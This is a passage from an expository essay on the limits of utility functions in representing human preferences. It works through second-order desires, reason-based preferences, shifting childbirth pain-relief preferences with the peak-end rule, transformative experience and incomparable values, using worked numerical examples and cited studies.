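where *u* is the person's ordinary utility function, *v* represents her ideals, and r(A) is the option on the menu against which she judges herself. Let *u* be 4 for the cinema and 2 for the letters, and let *v* be 0 and 3, as before. If she compares herself with the best option by her ideals, she can feel guilt but not pride. Sorting the letters then scores 2 + 3 − 3 = 2 and going to the cinema scores 4 + 0 − 3 = 1. If her brother had already sorted them and only the cinema was left, it would score 4, so she would be relieved to hear that he had finished. But if she compares herself with the worst option, she can feel pride but not guilt. Sorting scores 2 + 3 − 0 = 5, the cinema scores 4, and she would be sorry to miss the chance.

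In both versions she sorts the letters when she can do either, and so does a woman who has no second-order preferences and simply likes old letters. Ji proves that when the menu never changes, a second-order preference of this kind is indistinguishable from a first-order one. The philosopher Alfred Mele, whom Ji cites, similarly argued that someone who turns down a slice of cake may have no view about her own desires and merely want to lose weight slightly more than she wants the cake.

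Ji's formula requires that adding an option to the menu change the score of every other choice by the same amount. Someone's choices could violate this requirement, so the formula could turn out to be wrong, unlike the labels that made all of Maurice's choices consistent. The formula also shows that a single utility function can include second-order preferences if its outcomes record both the choice and the menu.

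However, Ji takes wanting a preference to mean wanting to *behave* as if one had it. Ji illustrates the difference with a wife annoyed about the dishes. She may mind that they are dirty, that her husband chose not to wash them, or that he would dislike washing them even if he did it willingly. Ji's model covers the second complaint but not the third. If the daughter spends all Saturday with the letters and feels nothing, she has behaved as her ideal requires but still lacks the desire she wanted.

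### Which preference the person stands behind

The daughter's cousin also prefers the cinema, and is happy about it. If the only outcomes are the two ways of spending Saturday, the same numbers represent both women's preferences, 2 for the cinema and 1 for the letters. Those numbers don't show that the daughter is ashamed of her preference. This is the best argument that higher-order preferences prevent a utility function from representing what people prefer. The economics paper *Mistakes or Reflexive Preferences* likewise argues for separating the preferences people identify with from those they do not.

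But a utility function only has to reproduce a ranking, and the two numbers correctly reproduce the ranking of Saturdays. Representing the shame as well requires asking both women to rank a larger set of outcomes, which includes what they would rather do. The cousin's two rows would be identical, while the daughter's would differ. The argument therefore rules out functions whose outcomes leave out preferences, just as earlier examples ruled out functions that left out the past.

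The larger table may not show which desires the daughter endorses. Gary Watson objected in *Free Agency* (1975) that a second-order desire is only another desire. If the daughter wants to go to the cinema but also wants to want something else, the second desire has no special authority merely because it is second-order. She might even reject it if she suspects that her wish to grieve is vanity.

She could appeal to a third-order desire, but the same question arises about that one, and so on. The psychologist Keith Stanovich, quoted in *Stanovich on CEV*, thinks three levels above the first is a realistic limit for most people. In his example, a smoker named John prefers not to prefer smoking, and on reflection endorses that second-order preference. Stanovich thinks the endorsement puts more pressure on John to stop wanting cigarettes. This may be true of John's psychology, but it doesn't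 answer Watson, because the endorsement is another preference that John could question.

The regress is mostly not a problem for the existence of a utility function. Each extra level at which the daughter either approves or disapproves doubles the number of outcomes, from four in the table to eight and then sixteen. The list stays finite, so the regress could be a problem only for someone who had thought about her desires at infinitely many levels, which nobody has done.

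Frankfurt first answered the regress by saying that a person can commit herself decisively to a desire, after which no further questions about higher orders arise. In his later articles, as T. M. Scanlon describes them, a person has the will she wants when she identifies *wholeheartedly* with some of her higher-order attitudes. Scanlon sees Frankfurt's focus shifting over 25 years from which desires are a person's own towards an ideal of psychic health. The daughter's utility function could give a higher number to being wholehearted than to being torn, but it would still not explain why wholeheartedness gives a desire authority, since someone can be wholehearted about a cruel desire.

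Watson himself distinguished what people want from what they value. He imagined a squash player who, losing badly, wants to smash his opponent in the face with his racquet but sees nothing good in doing so. If the daughter judges that mourning her father is worth doing, that judgement gives her wish to grieve its authority, whether the wish is first-order or higher-order. A utility function fitted to her all-things-considered preferences reflects the judgement only as far as it affects those preferences. If she thinks mourning is best but still prefers the cinema, a function over Saturdays has to rank the cinema first.

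Outsiders do not seem to look for second-order desires when they judge what someone is really like. Knobe (2024), in *Second-Order Desires Are Not What Matters*, describes Sandra, who craves heroin and wishes she didn't. People tend to think the craving is not part of her true self. But if Sandra has an aversion to heroin and wishes she could lose it to fit in with her friends, they tend to think the aversion is part of her true self. Knobe argues that people assign whatever they consider good to the true self. In a third case, Sandra is drawn to one university subject but thinks on reflection that she should study another, and neither subject is better. Most people then side with the unreflective urge. If Knobe is right, Kagan would probably see the daughter's true self in her wish to grieve and Seneca would see it in her going to the cinema, so their verdicts would be poor evidence of which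 preference she identifies with.

### Judgements that preferences are built from

If authority comes from judgements of value, a modeller might start with those judgements instead of preferences. People usually call an option brave, cruel, loyal or tactless rather than just better. These are *thick* concepts, which describe something and evaluate it at once. Someone who calls the daughter loyal for sorting the letters is saying that she is standing by her father when it is inconvenient, and is also praising her for it. "Good" and "preferable" are *thin* concepts, because they evaluate without describing.

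The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson holds that people value things in different ways, for example by loving one thing and respecting another, and that a choice makes sense when it properly expresses these attitudes. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) draws on Anderson's work to argue that people construct their preferences from reasons, many of which involve thick concepts, so an AI system that learned only what people prefer would have no basis for extending those preferences to new situations.

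They model a decision in three stages. A person first *evaluates* her options by separate standards, then *commensurates* the results, which means bringing them together into a ranking, and finally *decides*. Suppose the daughter judges her Saturday by loyalty to her father, kindness to her brother and enjoyment:

| | Loyalty | Kindness | Enjoyment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letters | 8 | 6 | 1 |
| Cinema | 2 | 1 | 7 |

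If she gives loyalty a weight of 0.4 and the others 0.3 each, the letters score

0.4 × 8 + 0.3 × 6 + 0.3 × 1 = 5.3,

and the cinema scores 3.2. She helps her brother, even though she would enjoy the film much more.

Now suppose her brother finds a note in which their father asks that nobody read his letters. Loyalty now counts against sorting them. If its score falls from 8 to −8, the total falls from 5.3 to −1.1, and she goes to the cinema. Someone who knew only the original total would have expected her to keep sorting, because that number leaves out the reason for her preference, which is needed to predict how it would change.

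The obvious reply is to use loyalty, kindness and enjoyment as inputs to the utility function, as in the calculation above. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues see much merit in this but think it is not enough. This approach requires people to always be able to combine their values into one ranking, which they may be unable to do. It also does not explain why loyalty deserves a weight of 0.4, and people may not know why either. In *Preference Based on Reasons*, Osherson and Weinstein (2012) develop a logic that represents reasons alongside preferences, and remark that the many reasons for and against an action combine "subliminally" into a decision.

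Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also object that treating these concepts as simple features hides how complicated they are. For example, judging whether an action is helpful requires working out what the other person is trying to achieve and whether the action contributed to it. This makes the inputs hard to calculate, but a function can still use them. The daughter's table only has to include the results of her judgements. A camera couldn't record how loyal she is being, but it couldn't have recorded the sincere sympathy that the widow wanted from her cousins either.

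The difficulty is greater for a modeller who wants to supply the inputs without asking her. A list of facts about who stood by whom, and what they gave up to do it, would be enough if the descriptive part of "loyal" could be separated from the evaluative part, but the philosopher John McDowell doubted that this is always possible. He argued that someone who did not share, or at least understand, the point of valuing loyalty might be unable to tell which new cases count as loyal. An observer might have seen the daughter praised a hundred times for keeping her father's belongings and still not realise that, after the note, loyalty means leaving the letters unread.

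## Choosing when to ask: childbirth before, during and after

A woman might prefer a birth without an epidural while she is pregnant, ask for an epidural during labor, and wish a month later that she had managed without one. Her preferences at each time can be complete and transitive, so each set can be represented by a utility function. But the three functions would rank the same births differently, so anyone who wants a single function for her has to choose when to ask.

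### A preference that reversed twice

In *Discount Functions and the Measurement of Patients' Values*, Christensen-Szalanski (1984) measured how 18 women weighed avoiding anaesthesia against avoiding pain about a month before giving birth, during labour and a month afterwards. Before the birth and in early labour, they preferred to avoid anaesthesia. In active labour, when contractions are strong and close together, their preferences shifted suddenly towards avoiding pain. A month after the birth, they had shifted back. The economist George Loewenstein later pointed out that women who had given birth before also reversed their preferences.

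Eighteen women are too few to show how common such reversals are. If half of a random sample of 18 switched, the true share could be anywhere from about a quarter to three quarters. Epidurals have also improved since 1984. *Women's expectations about birth, requests for pain relief in labor* (Sutton, Detering and colleagues, 2023) cites a review of studies since 2005 that found no difference in caesarean or forceps births between women with and without an epidural. Some of the women in 1984 may have had medical reasons for refusing anaesthesia that no longer apply.

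Christensen-Szalanski explained the reversals with *discount functions*, which describe how much less people care about something the further away it is. In one common form,

value now = value on arrival / (1 + k × delay).

Suppose that relief is worth 6 to a woman at the moment of the worst pain, and that having given birth without anaesthesia is worth 10 to her eight hours later. If *k* is 0.2 per hour (all these numbers are invented), the two are worth this much to her at different times:

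| When she is asked | Relief | Birth without anaesthesia |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days before the worst pain | 0.04 | 0.07 |
| 10 hours before | 2.0 | 2.2 |
| During the worst pain | 6.0 | 3.8 |

She changes her mind because relief gains value faster than the achievement does as both come closer. If both lost the same fraction of their value with every hour of delay, their ratio would stay the same and she would never switch. The formula also fits the second reversal, at least if she is thinking about another birth, because that labour is a long way off.

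Loewenstein preferred a different explanation, that severe pain changes what people want while it lasts and that people who feel calm underestimate this change, even if they have experienced it before.

A woman can also change her choice only because she has learned something, like the guest who stayed away from tea after the offer of cocaine. Suppose a birth without an epidural is worth 10 to her if labour is short and 2 if it is long, while a birth with one is worth 6 either way. A month beforehand she thinks a short labour has a probability of 0.7, so going without scores

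0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 2 = 7.6,

and she plans to refuse. After fifteen hours she knows that this labour is a long one. Going without now scores 2, so she asks for the epidural. To test this explanation, one could ask her afterwards about the labour she actually had. If she now wishes she had refused the epidural in that long labour, new information about its length cannot explain why she asked for it.

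### Plans and births

Larger studies confirm that many women depart from their plans. *Initial Preference for Labor Without Neuraxial Analgesia and Actual Use* (Kpéa, Bonnet and colleagues, 2015) analysed a French national survey of 7,123 women who were at low risk of a caesarean and gave birth vaginally. Of these women, 26% had initially preferred to do without an epidural or similar injection near the spine, but 52% of that group had one.

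Kpéa and colleagues looked at which of these women departed from their plan. Those who received oxytocin, a hormone that strengthens contractions, were 2.4 times as likely to have the injection. Doctors often give oxytocin when labour is slow, so this fits the explanation that women learn how their labour is going. But women were also 1.4 times as likely to have the injection in hospitals with an anaesthetist on site around the clock, so an observer who inferred preferences from what women received would partly be measuring hospital staffing. The women reported their initial preference only after the birth. If some of them remembered their plan as closer to what happened than it was, the true share who departed from it would be higher than 52%.

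Other surveys asked women before they gave birth. Klomp, de Jonge and colleagues (2013), in *Dutch women in midwife-led care at the onset of labour*, found that 15.9% of 1,511 women wanted drugs for the pain and 15.2% used them, though these were not necessarily the same women. In *Childbirth Satisfaction during the COVID-19 Pandemic in a Hospital in Southwestern Spain*, 73.3% of 116 women had planned to have an epidural, and 70.7% followed their plan, whether it was to have one or not. Lindholm and Hildingsson (2015), in *Women's preferences and received pain relief in childbirth*, report that women in northern Sweden mostly got the pain relief they had wanted.

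Sutton and colleagues interviewed 15 women in Melbourne at 36 weeks of pregnancy, soon after the birth, and six months later. All were having their first baby and hoped to avoid drugs, and all asked for some in labour. Most had said that they would use gas and air if other methods failed, so asking for it was part of their plan rather than a change of mind.

One participant, Louise, did reverse her preference. She had wanted to avoid an epidural, then asked for one repeatedly while a midwife tried to talk her out of it, and eventually got it. Indigo, by contrast, had listed an epidural among the methods she would use. When she asked for pain relief, staff told her that she was coping well and offered to turn up the gas. They could not have been deferring to her plan, because it agreed with her request.

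Staff delayed or never met the requests of nine of the 15 women. More than half of those nine developed trauma that required treatment or left them afraid of another birth, compared with one of the six women whose requests staff met at once. Fifteen cases are too few to show that the delays caused the trauma. Some of the nine also had forceps deliveries, and one gave birth six weeks early after a labour of 90 minutes, which left no time for pain relief. Still, anyone who would hold a woman to her plan has to consider the harm that refusing her request might do.

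### What the pain means while it lasts

A woman who plans for labour is partly guessing what the pain will mean to her. For *The meaning of labour pain*, Whitburn, Jones and colleagues (2017) interviewed 21 first-time mothers in Melbourne, nearly all of them within three weeks of giving birth. Women who saw the pain as productive, because each contraction brought the baby closer, tended to feel they could cope, while those who saw it as a threat, or as pain "for nothing", tended to ask for help. The same woman often moved from one view to the other.

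News from a midwife alone could change a woman's mind about pain relief. One woman cried when she heard that her cervix had opened only 3 centimetres, because she expected the pain to be much worse by 8. She said she would have managed with gas if staff had told her she was already at 8. A monitor would have recorded the same contractions in either case, but the value she placed on an hour of pain depended on how many more hours she expected.

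These interviews can't establish that meaning changed the pain. Unbearable pain may instead have led women to conclude that something was wrong, or a slow labour might have caused both the pain and the discouragement. The mothers already knew how their labours had ended when they described them, and seven of the 21 had had unplanned caesareans, which could have made the earlier pain seem wasted. An experiment that randomly varied what midwives told women about their progress could separate these explanations, though it would be hard to justify deceiving anyone. Whitburn and colleagues accept that some labours are so long and difficult that the pain becomes unmanageable whatever a woman thinks about it.

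Some women find no redeeming meaning in labour pain at any time. *Women's experiences of pharmacological and non-pharmacological pain relief methods for labour*, a review of interview studies, quotes a woman who screamed for an epidural and gave birth without any medication. "I don't like pain, and it hurts very bad," she said, and she could not understand why anyone would choose it. A utility function for her would not need a term for the meaning of the pain. Someone who assumed that all women find labour pain rewarding would get her preference wrong before, during and after the birth.

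Other women feel neutral about the birth. McKelvin, Downe and Thomson (2025), in *Exploring Childbirth Experiences through a Salutogenic Lens*, asked ten first-time mothers to classify their births twelve weeks afterwards. Four said positive, five said neutral and one said traumatic. Several had avoided making a birth plan because they had seen friends distraught when their plans failed. A modeller who relied only on birth plans would have little evidence of these women's preferences.

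### Moments and memories

Even if a woman cares only about how much labour hurts, her answer depends on when someone asks her. *Decision utility* is what her choices show, and *experienced utility* is how the birth feels. Kahneman and colleagues divide experienced utility into *instant utility*, how good or bad a single moment feels; *total utility*, the sum of those moments; and *remembered utility*, how she rates the whole episode afterwards.

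Total and remembered utility can disagree about which of two episodes was worse. According to the *peak-end rule*, people remember an episode roughly as the average of its worst moment and its last one, or the best and the last if it was pleasant. Suppose one labour has hourly pain scores of 5, 7 and 9, and another has 5, 7, 9, 5 and 3. The total pain is 21 in the first and 29 in the second. But the peak-end rule gives

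(9 + 9) / 2 = 9 for the first and (9 + 3) / 2 = 6 for the second.

The second labour contains all the pain of the first and two more painful hours, yet she would remember it as milder.

Experiments have produced this pattern with other kinds of pain. *Prolonging Medical Procedures to Exploit the Peak-End Rule* describes one in which volunteers held a hand in 14°C water for 60 seconds. In another trial, they did the same and then kept the hand in for 30 more seconds while the water warmed to 15°C, which most still found painful. When asked which trial they would repeat, most chose the longer one.

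The colonoscopy research that Kahneman and colleagues describe gave similar results. When patients rated their own discomfort during the procedure, the average of each patient's worst and last ratings had a correlation of 0.67 with the patient's later judgment of the procedure, close to the correlation found using an observer's estimates. The procedure's length averaged 23 minutes and varied widely, but its correlation with the later judgment was only 0.03. In a trial with 682 patients, doctors left the instrument in place for about a minute longer in a randomly chosen half. The extra minute was uncomfortable, but for many patients it was less painful than what came before, and patients in this group rated the procedure as less bad overall.

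In 2014, Eran Chajut, Dan Ariely and colleagues tested the peak-end rule by comparing the pain that women reported during labour with the pain they remembered two days and two months after the birth. The memories were biased towards the average of the worst pain and the final pain, while the length of the labour had little effect. Women whose labour ended with an epidural also remembered it differently from those whose labour ended without one, as the rule predicts. Two months after the birth, the effect was weaker in women who had given birth before.

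In a smaller study, *Prospective longitudinal cohort questionnaire assessment of labouring women's preference* (2014), 40 women said what they would prefer, instead of what they remembered. They chose between milder pain for longer and stronger pain for a shorter time, with intensity multiplied by time kept the same. They preferred the milder, longer pain, and more strongly after giving birth than before. Suppose a woman prefers six hours of pain at level 4 to three hours at level 8. Both come to 24, so adding up her pain scores can't explain her preference. But a sum of how bad each hour is for her can explain it, if an hour at level 8 is more than twice as bad as an hour at level 4. The peak-end rule would also favour the milder pain, so the study doesn't show which of the two explains the women's preference.

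Newer research supports part of the rule. Alaybek, Dalal and colleagues (2022) combined many studies in *All's well that ends (and peaks) well?* and found a large peak-end effect, stronger than the effect of an experience's length or beginning. The end seems to matter less in some settings. In *Effect of the trajectory of exertional breathlessness on symptom recall and anticipation*, 47 people finished an exercise test with two extra minutes of lighter work. Their worst breathlessness accounted for 43% of the variation in what they remembered, and adding their final breathlessness did not improve the prediction.

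The rule also fits some kinds of memory better than others. *End-of-visit experience and patient trust in traditional Chinese medicine outpatient care* summarises research in which the effect weakened between three and seven weeks after the event, as people relied less on details and more on general knowledge about such events. When people rated whole days, their average feeling during the day predicted their ratings best, and they largely ignored how the day had ended. A modeller who relies on memory therefore also has to choose whether to use the memory at two days, two months or ten years.

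The peak-end rule can be written as a sum of step-by-step rewards, provided the state records the past, as it had to for promises. Each hour, add half of any increase in the worst pain so far and half of the change in current pain (a fall counts as negative). For the longer labour above, the five steps are

5 + 2 + 2 − 2 − 1 = 6.

The state has to include the worst pain so far and the pain in the previous hour. The total here measures how bad she remembers the labour being, so it would have a minus sign in a utility function.

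Kahneman and colleagues argue that total utility, with every moment counting equally, is the right measure of an episode once someone has decided that experienced utility is what matters. They do not claim that experienced utility is always what matters. A woman giving birth can care about much more than total pain. She can want the birth to be her own achievement, and she can care about her memory of it for its own sake.

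### Trusting the plan, the moment or the memory

Suppose that a woman can give birth without drugs, with gas and air, or with an epidural. She rates them differently at three times:

| | A month before | In active labour | A month after |
|---|---|---|---|
| No drugs | 10 | 0 | 6 |
| Gas and air | 7 | 4 | 8 |
| Epidural | 2 | 10 | 5 |

Before the birth, a woman plans to use no drugs because she wants to feel all of it. During labour, she wants an epidural to stop the pain. Looking back, she thinks gas and air would have been the best choice, because it would have eased the worst contractions and still let her feel the birth as her own.

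The best reason to trust the plan is that she made it when she had time to think about what the birth would mean in the rest of her life. Odysseus similarly had his sailors tie him to the mast and told them to ignore whatever he said once he heard the Sirens. But he knew what the Sirens would do to him, and a woman expecting her first child may not know how much labour will hurt.

During labour, a woman knows what the pain is like and how this particular labour is going. Anyone who overrules her at that point makes her bear pain that she is asking them to stop. But severe pain can push everything else out of her mind, including things she will care about next week.

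After childbirth, a woman has felt the pain and no longer has to act under its pressure. She may live with the memory for fifty years, and it shapes her later choices. *Qualitative exploration of women's experiences of intramuscular pethidine or remifentanil patient-controlled analgesia* describes a woman who had been determined to avoid an epidural the first time, but had one, and approached her next birth "with an open mind". However, if memory largely ignores duration, a utility function based on it could rank a birth with extra hours of pain above a shorter one because it ended more gently.

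One could instead give each time its own utility function. This represents all three rankings accurately, and they don't contradict one another, just as two people can want different things without contradiction. Each function could guide the decisions made at its own time, but some early decisions limit later ones. If the woman books a hospital with no anaesthetist at night, that choice may determine what happens in July, whatever she wants by then.

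Combining the functions gives a single answer, which depends on the weights. With equal weights, gas and air wins with an average of 6.3, ahead of the epidural at 5.7 and no drugs at 5.3. If the ratings in labour count for half and the others for a quarter each, the epidural wins with 6.75. If the plan counts for 0.6 and the others for 0.2 each, no drugs wins with 7.2. Weighting each rating by how long she holds it would give nearly all the weight to memory, since labour lasts hours. A small improvement in how she remembers labour could then outweigh almost any amount of pain during it.

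The averages also depend on the unit of each cardinal utility function, which is arbitrary. Her ratings in labour could just as well be 0, 8 and 20, and the epidural would then win with equal weights. To combine the functions, we need to know whether a one-unit difference in June matters as much as a one-unit difference in July, and her choices at each time don't reveal this. Economists have the same problem when they try to add up the utilities of different people.

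A different way to combine them is to ask her in June about her possible changes of mind. Suppose she gives these values:

- no epidural, and she never asks for one: 10
- an epidural, after she asks for one: 6
- no epidural, although she asks for one: −5

She plans to go without an epidural, but she also wants the staff to give her one if she asks. Her preference can be represented by including her later desire in the outcome, as with the daughter's wish to prefer her father's letters. This turns many apparent conflicts between what a woman plans and what she wants in labour into a single conditional plan, like the plans of the women in Melbourne who would use gas if they needed it. It cannot remove every conflict, because another woman might rank the third outcome above the second in June, wanting the staff to hold her to her plan, and reject that ranking in labour.

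### Experiences that cannot be valued in advance

The philosopher L. A. Paul argued in *Transformative Experience* (2014) that some choices raise a deeper problem than a change of mind. An experience is *epistemically transformative* if having it is the only way to find out what it is like, as with tasting a fruit unlike any you have eaten. It is *personally transformative* if it changes what you care about. Paul's main example is having a first child, which she thinks is usually both. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

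1. To choose rationally in the usual way, a person needs to assign a value to each outcome.
2. The value she cares about depends on what the outcome would be like for her.
3. She can't know what a transformative experience is like before she has it.
4. So she can't assign it a value in advance, and she can't choose rationally in this way.

Paul wrote about becoming a parent, and other philosophers have extended the idea to pregnancy. Fiona Woollard argues that someone who has never been pregnant cannot fully know what pregnancy is like, and that this matters for debates about what society may ask of pregnant women. The idea also seems to apply to first labours. One mother interviewed by Whitburn and colleagues said of the pain, "I wouldn't even know what to compare it to."

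Women who had given birth before also changed their minds during labour, though, so unfamiliarity with labour does not fully explain the changes. Presumably they either could not recall the pain well enough or wanted something different while it lasted.

Richard Pettigrew replies that a person can be uncertain about her own utilities in the same way that she is uncertain about the weather. Suppose a woman thinks there is a 60% chance that a birth without drugs would be worth 10 to her and a 40% chance that it would be worth −5, while an epidural is worth 3. Going without drugs then has an expected utility of

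0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−5) = 4,

so she should plan to go without. She does not need to imagine the birth to do this sum. She can base the probabilities on what women like her have said about their births, paying more attention to those who resemble her.

Paul objects that a woman who used statistics to decide whether to have a child, and ignored how she herself imagined parenthood, would no longer be choosing from her own point of view. Paul suggests that she can instead choose for the sake of *revelation*, to discover what the experience is like and who she will become. The client who was "curious to see if I could bear labour pain" may have had such a motive. A utility function can include the value of finding out, which does not depend on whether she enjoys what she discovers. But then she has to know how much finding out is worth to her, and some discoveries could be dreadful.

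Paul's objection is also weaker for pain relief than for parenthood. People normally rely on other patients' reports when deciding on an operation, and nobody thinks this makes the decision someone else's. A woman who wants to give birth without drugs for reasons of her own can use other women's reports to judge how likely she is to get what she wants.

Krister Bykvist and Orri Stefánsson (2017) argue that a person can have reasonable beliefs about how good or bad an experience would be without knowing how it would feel. Someone who has never broken a leg knows enough to avoid it. A first-time mother can likewise believe that an unmedicated birth would be a great achievement and would hurt more than anything she has felt. Those beliefs will be enough for some women to choose, but for others the choice may depend entirely on a detail they can't imagine, such as whether they could keep thinking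 clearly through the pain.

These replies mostly concern the first kind of transformation. Even if she predicts the experience perfectly, it may change what she values. Suppose a woman would end up with different values depending on which birth she had:

| | Value of a birth without drugs | Value of a birth with an epidural |
|---|---|---|
| After a birth without drugs | 9 | 4 |
| After a birth with an epidural | 3 | 8 |

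She will be glad of whichever birth she has. She therefore can't use her later memory to choose between them, because which one she later prefers depends on her choice. Comparing the 9 with the 8 would require both later versions of her to use the same unit.

In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), Pettigrew takes a weighted average of a person's past, present and possible future utilities, and lets people give different weights to different selves. If this woman currently values the births at 6 and 5, and gives half the weight to her present self and half to the self that each choice would create, a birth without drugs scores 7.5 and a birth with an epidural 6.5. Like the average of her plan, her labour and her memory, this average depends on a common scale and on weights. Pettigrew thinks that utilities can be compared between selves. If they cannot, each of her selves still has a utility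 function, but she cannot use this kind of calculation to choose between the births.

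## Handling values that cannot be compared

Some people neither prefer one of two options nor consider them equally good. A utility function cannot represent this, because giving the options the same number means they are equally good, and giving them different numbers means one is preferred. A woman who wants an epidural only while she is in labour is a different case, because she has a clear preference at each time.

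Suppose a widow is choosing where to spend the anniversary of her husband's death. At the cottage where they spent their summers, everything would remind her of him, and it would hurt. At a spa hotel she would be comfortable, but the weekend would mean nothing to her. After thinking about it for a week, she prefers neither. If the hotel then offers a free dinner, she prefers the hotel with dinner to the hotel without it, but she still has no preference between the hotel with dinner and the cottage.

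If a utility function *u* represented her preferences, three things would have to be true:

1. u(cottage) = u(hotel), because she prefers neither.
2. u(cottage) = u(hotel with dinner), because she prefers neither.
3. u(hotel with dinner) > u(hotel), because she likes the dinner.

Suppose someone has no preference between a hotel weekend and another trip, and still has none when the hotel adds a free dinner, even though she prefers the hotel weekend with dinner to the one without. If she had been indifferent at the start, the free dinner would have made her prefer the hotel. It didn't, so her preferences are incomplete, meaning she ranks the hotel weekend neither above, below, nor equal to the other trip. Philosophers call this the *small-improvement argument*.

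One small improvement doesn't prove this, because she might only notice differences in utility above some threshold δ, like the man with Quinn's device. Suppose δ is 1, and the hotel scores 0, the cottage 0.6 and the hotel with dinner 1.2. She notices the dinner, but the cottage is too close to both hotel weekends for her to prefer either. A second improvement can rule this out. If the hotel also offers a better room, and she prefers that to the hotel with dinner alone, the best hotel weekend must score more than 2. The cottage scores at most 1, because she doesn't prefer it to the basic hotel weekend, so she should prefer the best hotel weekend to the cottage. If she still has no preference, a threshold does not explain her indecision.

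### Incomparable, on a par, vague or unknown

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz held that two options are incomparable if neither is better and one could be slightly improved without becoming better than the other. On this view, neither weekend is better, they are not equally good, and the widow can reasonably choose either.

The philosopher Ruth Chang thinks the weekends can still be compared. In *The Possibility of Parity*, she asks whether Mozart or Michelangelo was more creative. Neither seems to be, and a slightly more creative Mozart would not clearly surpass Michelangelo. She then describes a series of composers from Mozart down to a very bad one, each slightly less creative than the last. Michelangelo is clearly more creative than the bad composer, so those two are comparable. Chang argues that one small step up the series cannot make a comparable pair incomparable, so Michelangelo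 must be comparable with Mozart as well. Since neither is more creative and they are not equally creative, she concludes that they stand in a fourth relation, *parity*.

Chang's argument resembles the puzzle about heaps, where removing one grain of sand never seems to turn a heap into something else, but removing all of them does. In *Heaps and Chains*, Elson (2014) argues that Chang's series relies on the vagueness of "comparable" in the same way, and that Chang's defence covers only one of the two ways vagueness could undermine the argument.

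Broome thinks that "better" itself is vague in these cases. If the hotel kept adding luxuries, it would eventually be better than the cottage, but there is presumably no exact point at which this happens. Near the transition, it would be false that the cottage is better and unclear whether the hotel is. Broome thinks this asymmetry would be enough to make the hotel better, so the case would not be unclear. He concludes that a range in which neither is definitely better cannot have vague boundaries. Since sharp boundaries are implausible, he argues that the whole range must be vague. Critics have offered counterexamples to the principle that such an asymmetry makes one option better.

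In *Are Hard Cases Vague Cases?*, Chang objects that people can resolve vague cases arbitrarily, but not hard comparisons. If it is unclear whether a man is bald, we can decide to call him bald, and there is nothing left to find out. But if the widow tossed a coin to settle which weekend was better, she could still wonder whether the chosen weekend really was better.

Perhaps one weekend is better, or they are exactly equal, and she doesn't know which. Chang rejects this explanation too in *Parity, Interval Value, and Choice*. The free dinner gives some reason to doubt it. Suppose the widow thinks the cottage is equally likely to be better by 5 or worse by 5. The two weekends then have the same expected value, so adding a dinner worth 1 to the hotel should make her choose it. If it doesn't, either she has no definite probabilities or ignorance doesn't fully explain her difficulty in choosing.

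Only ignorance leaves her with a single utility function, although she cannot yet say what it is. Parity rules one out, as incomparability does, because the cottage's number cannot equal two different numbers for the hotel. If "better" is vague, each way of making it precise gives a complete ranking with its own utility function. One of the two weekends is at least as good as the other in every such ranking, so that claim would be true, whereas Raz would say it is false.

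These philosophers mainly discuss which option is better, and that can differ from which option a person prefers. A widow might think the weekends are incomparable and still firmly prefer the cottage.

### A set of utility functions

The usual repair is to replace the single function with a set of them. A person ranks A at least as high as B exactly when

u(A) ≥ u(B) for every function *u* in the set.

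If some functions put A higher and others put B higher, she has no preference between them.

Suppose the widow scores each weekend for meaning and comfort but can't say exactly how much each should count. One function, u₁, gives meaning a weight of 0.7 and comfort 0.3. The other, u₂, reverses the weights:

| | Meaning | Comfort | u₁ | u₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cottage | 9 | 1 | 6.6 | 3.4 |
| Hotel | 1 | 8 | 3.1 | 5.9 |
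| Hotel with dinner | 1 | 9 | 3.4 | 6.6 |

Both functions rank the hotel with dinner above the hotel without it, so she prefers the hotel with dinner. One function ranks the cottage above both hotel weekends and the other ranks it below both, so she doesn't prefer the cottage to either of them, or either of them to the cottage. Adding the functions for every weight between 0.3 and 0.7 wouldn't change her preferences, because whenever u₁ and u₂ rank two options the same way, so do all the functions between them.

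For the hotel to beat the cottage on u₁ as well, its comfort would have to rise from 8 to nearly 20. If she narrowed the weight on meaning to between 0.45 and 0.48, the free dinner would settle the choice in the hotel's favor, since the hotel with dinner wins at any weight below 0.5.

A set of utility functions can represent preferences over gambles if one gamble is ranked at least as high as another exactly when its expected utility is at least as high under every function in the set. Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok, in *Expected Utility Without the Completeness Axiom*, prove that such a set exists if the preferences meet the standard conditions of expected utility theory apart from completeness. The prizes must form a compact metric space, as any finite list of prizes does. Any two sets that represent the same preferences differ only in ways that don't affect any comparison, such as rescaling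 a function or adding a weighted average of functions already in the set.

The theorem still requires continuity, so it does not cover the preferences of the widow who can compare all her options but would accept no risk of forgetting her husband in exchange for comfort.

Incomplete preferences can also come from beliefs. In a model by the economist Truman Bewley, a person has one utility function and a set of probabilities, and prefers an option only if it is better on all of them. For the widow who found the letter, taking the pill has an expected utility of 0.6, and refusing it has an expected utility equal to the probability that her husband was faithful. If she can only say that this probability lies between 0.5 and 0.8, she has no preference about the pill. Learning more about her husband could give her one. More information would not help her choose between the cottage and the hotel,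 because she already knows what each weekend would be like.

### When she has to choose

The widow has to book something by Friday, and a set of utility functions can exclude some options without determining which of the rest she should book. She should not choose the hotel without dinner if she can have it with dinner. If she is willing to toss a coin, she should also reject a visit to her sister that scores 4.6 on both functions. A toss between the cottage and the hotel with dinner has an expected utility of 5 on both, so she prefers the toss to the visit, even though she prefers neither the cottage nor the hotel to the visit.

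Choosing freely among the remaining options can leave her worse off. Suppose she has booked the hotel with dinner and a friend offers to swap it for the cottage. She has no preference between them, so she agrees. The next day someone offers her the hotel without dinner in exchange for the cottage, and she agrees again. She has now given up the dinner for nothing, though neither swap went against her preferences. She can avoid this by never accepting an option worse than one she has already given up, but then her choice depends on the past, and the state must record what she gave up.

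Bewley's own rule was to keep to the status quo unless an alternative is better under every probability distribution being considered. Under this rule, the widow would go to the cottage if she goes there every year. On the first anniversary, the rule doesn't settle the choice because there is no status quo yet.

Policymakers face a similar problem when they want to help the people who are worst off. Burone and Decancq (2026), in *Incomplete Preferences, Well-Being Measurement, and the Identification of the Worst-Off*, surveyed 2,050 Dutch adults about income, health and social relations. They measured how well off someone is by the income that, together with perfect health and social relations, she would find as good as her present life. When respondents compared their lives with alternatives, 26% answered "Don't know" at least once, which left a range of incomes instead of a single figure.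 Burone and Decancq prove that any measure meeting four conditions must have the form

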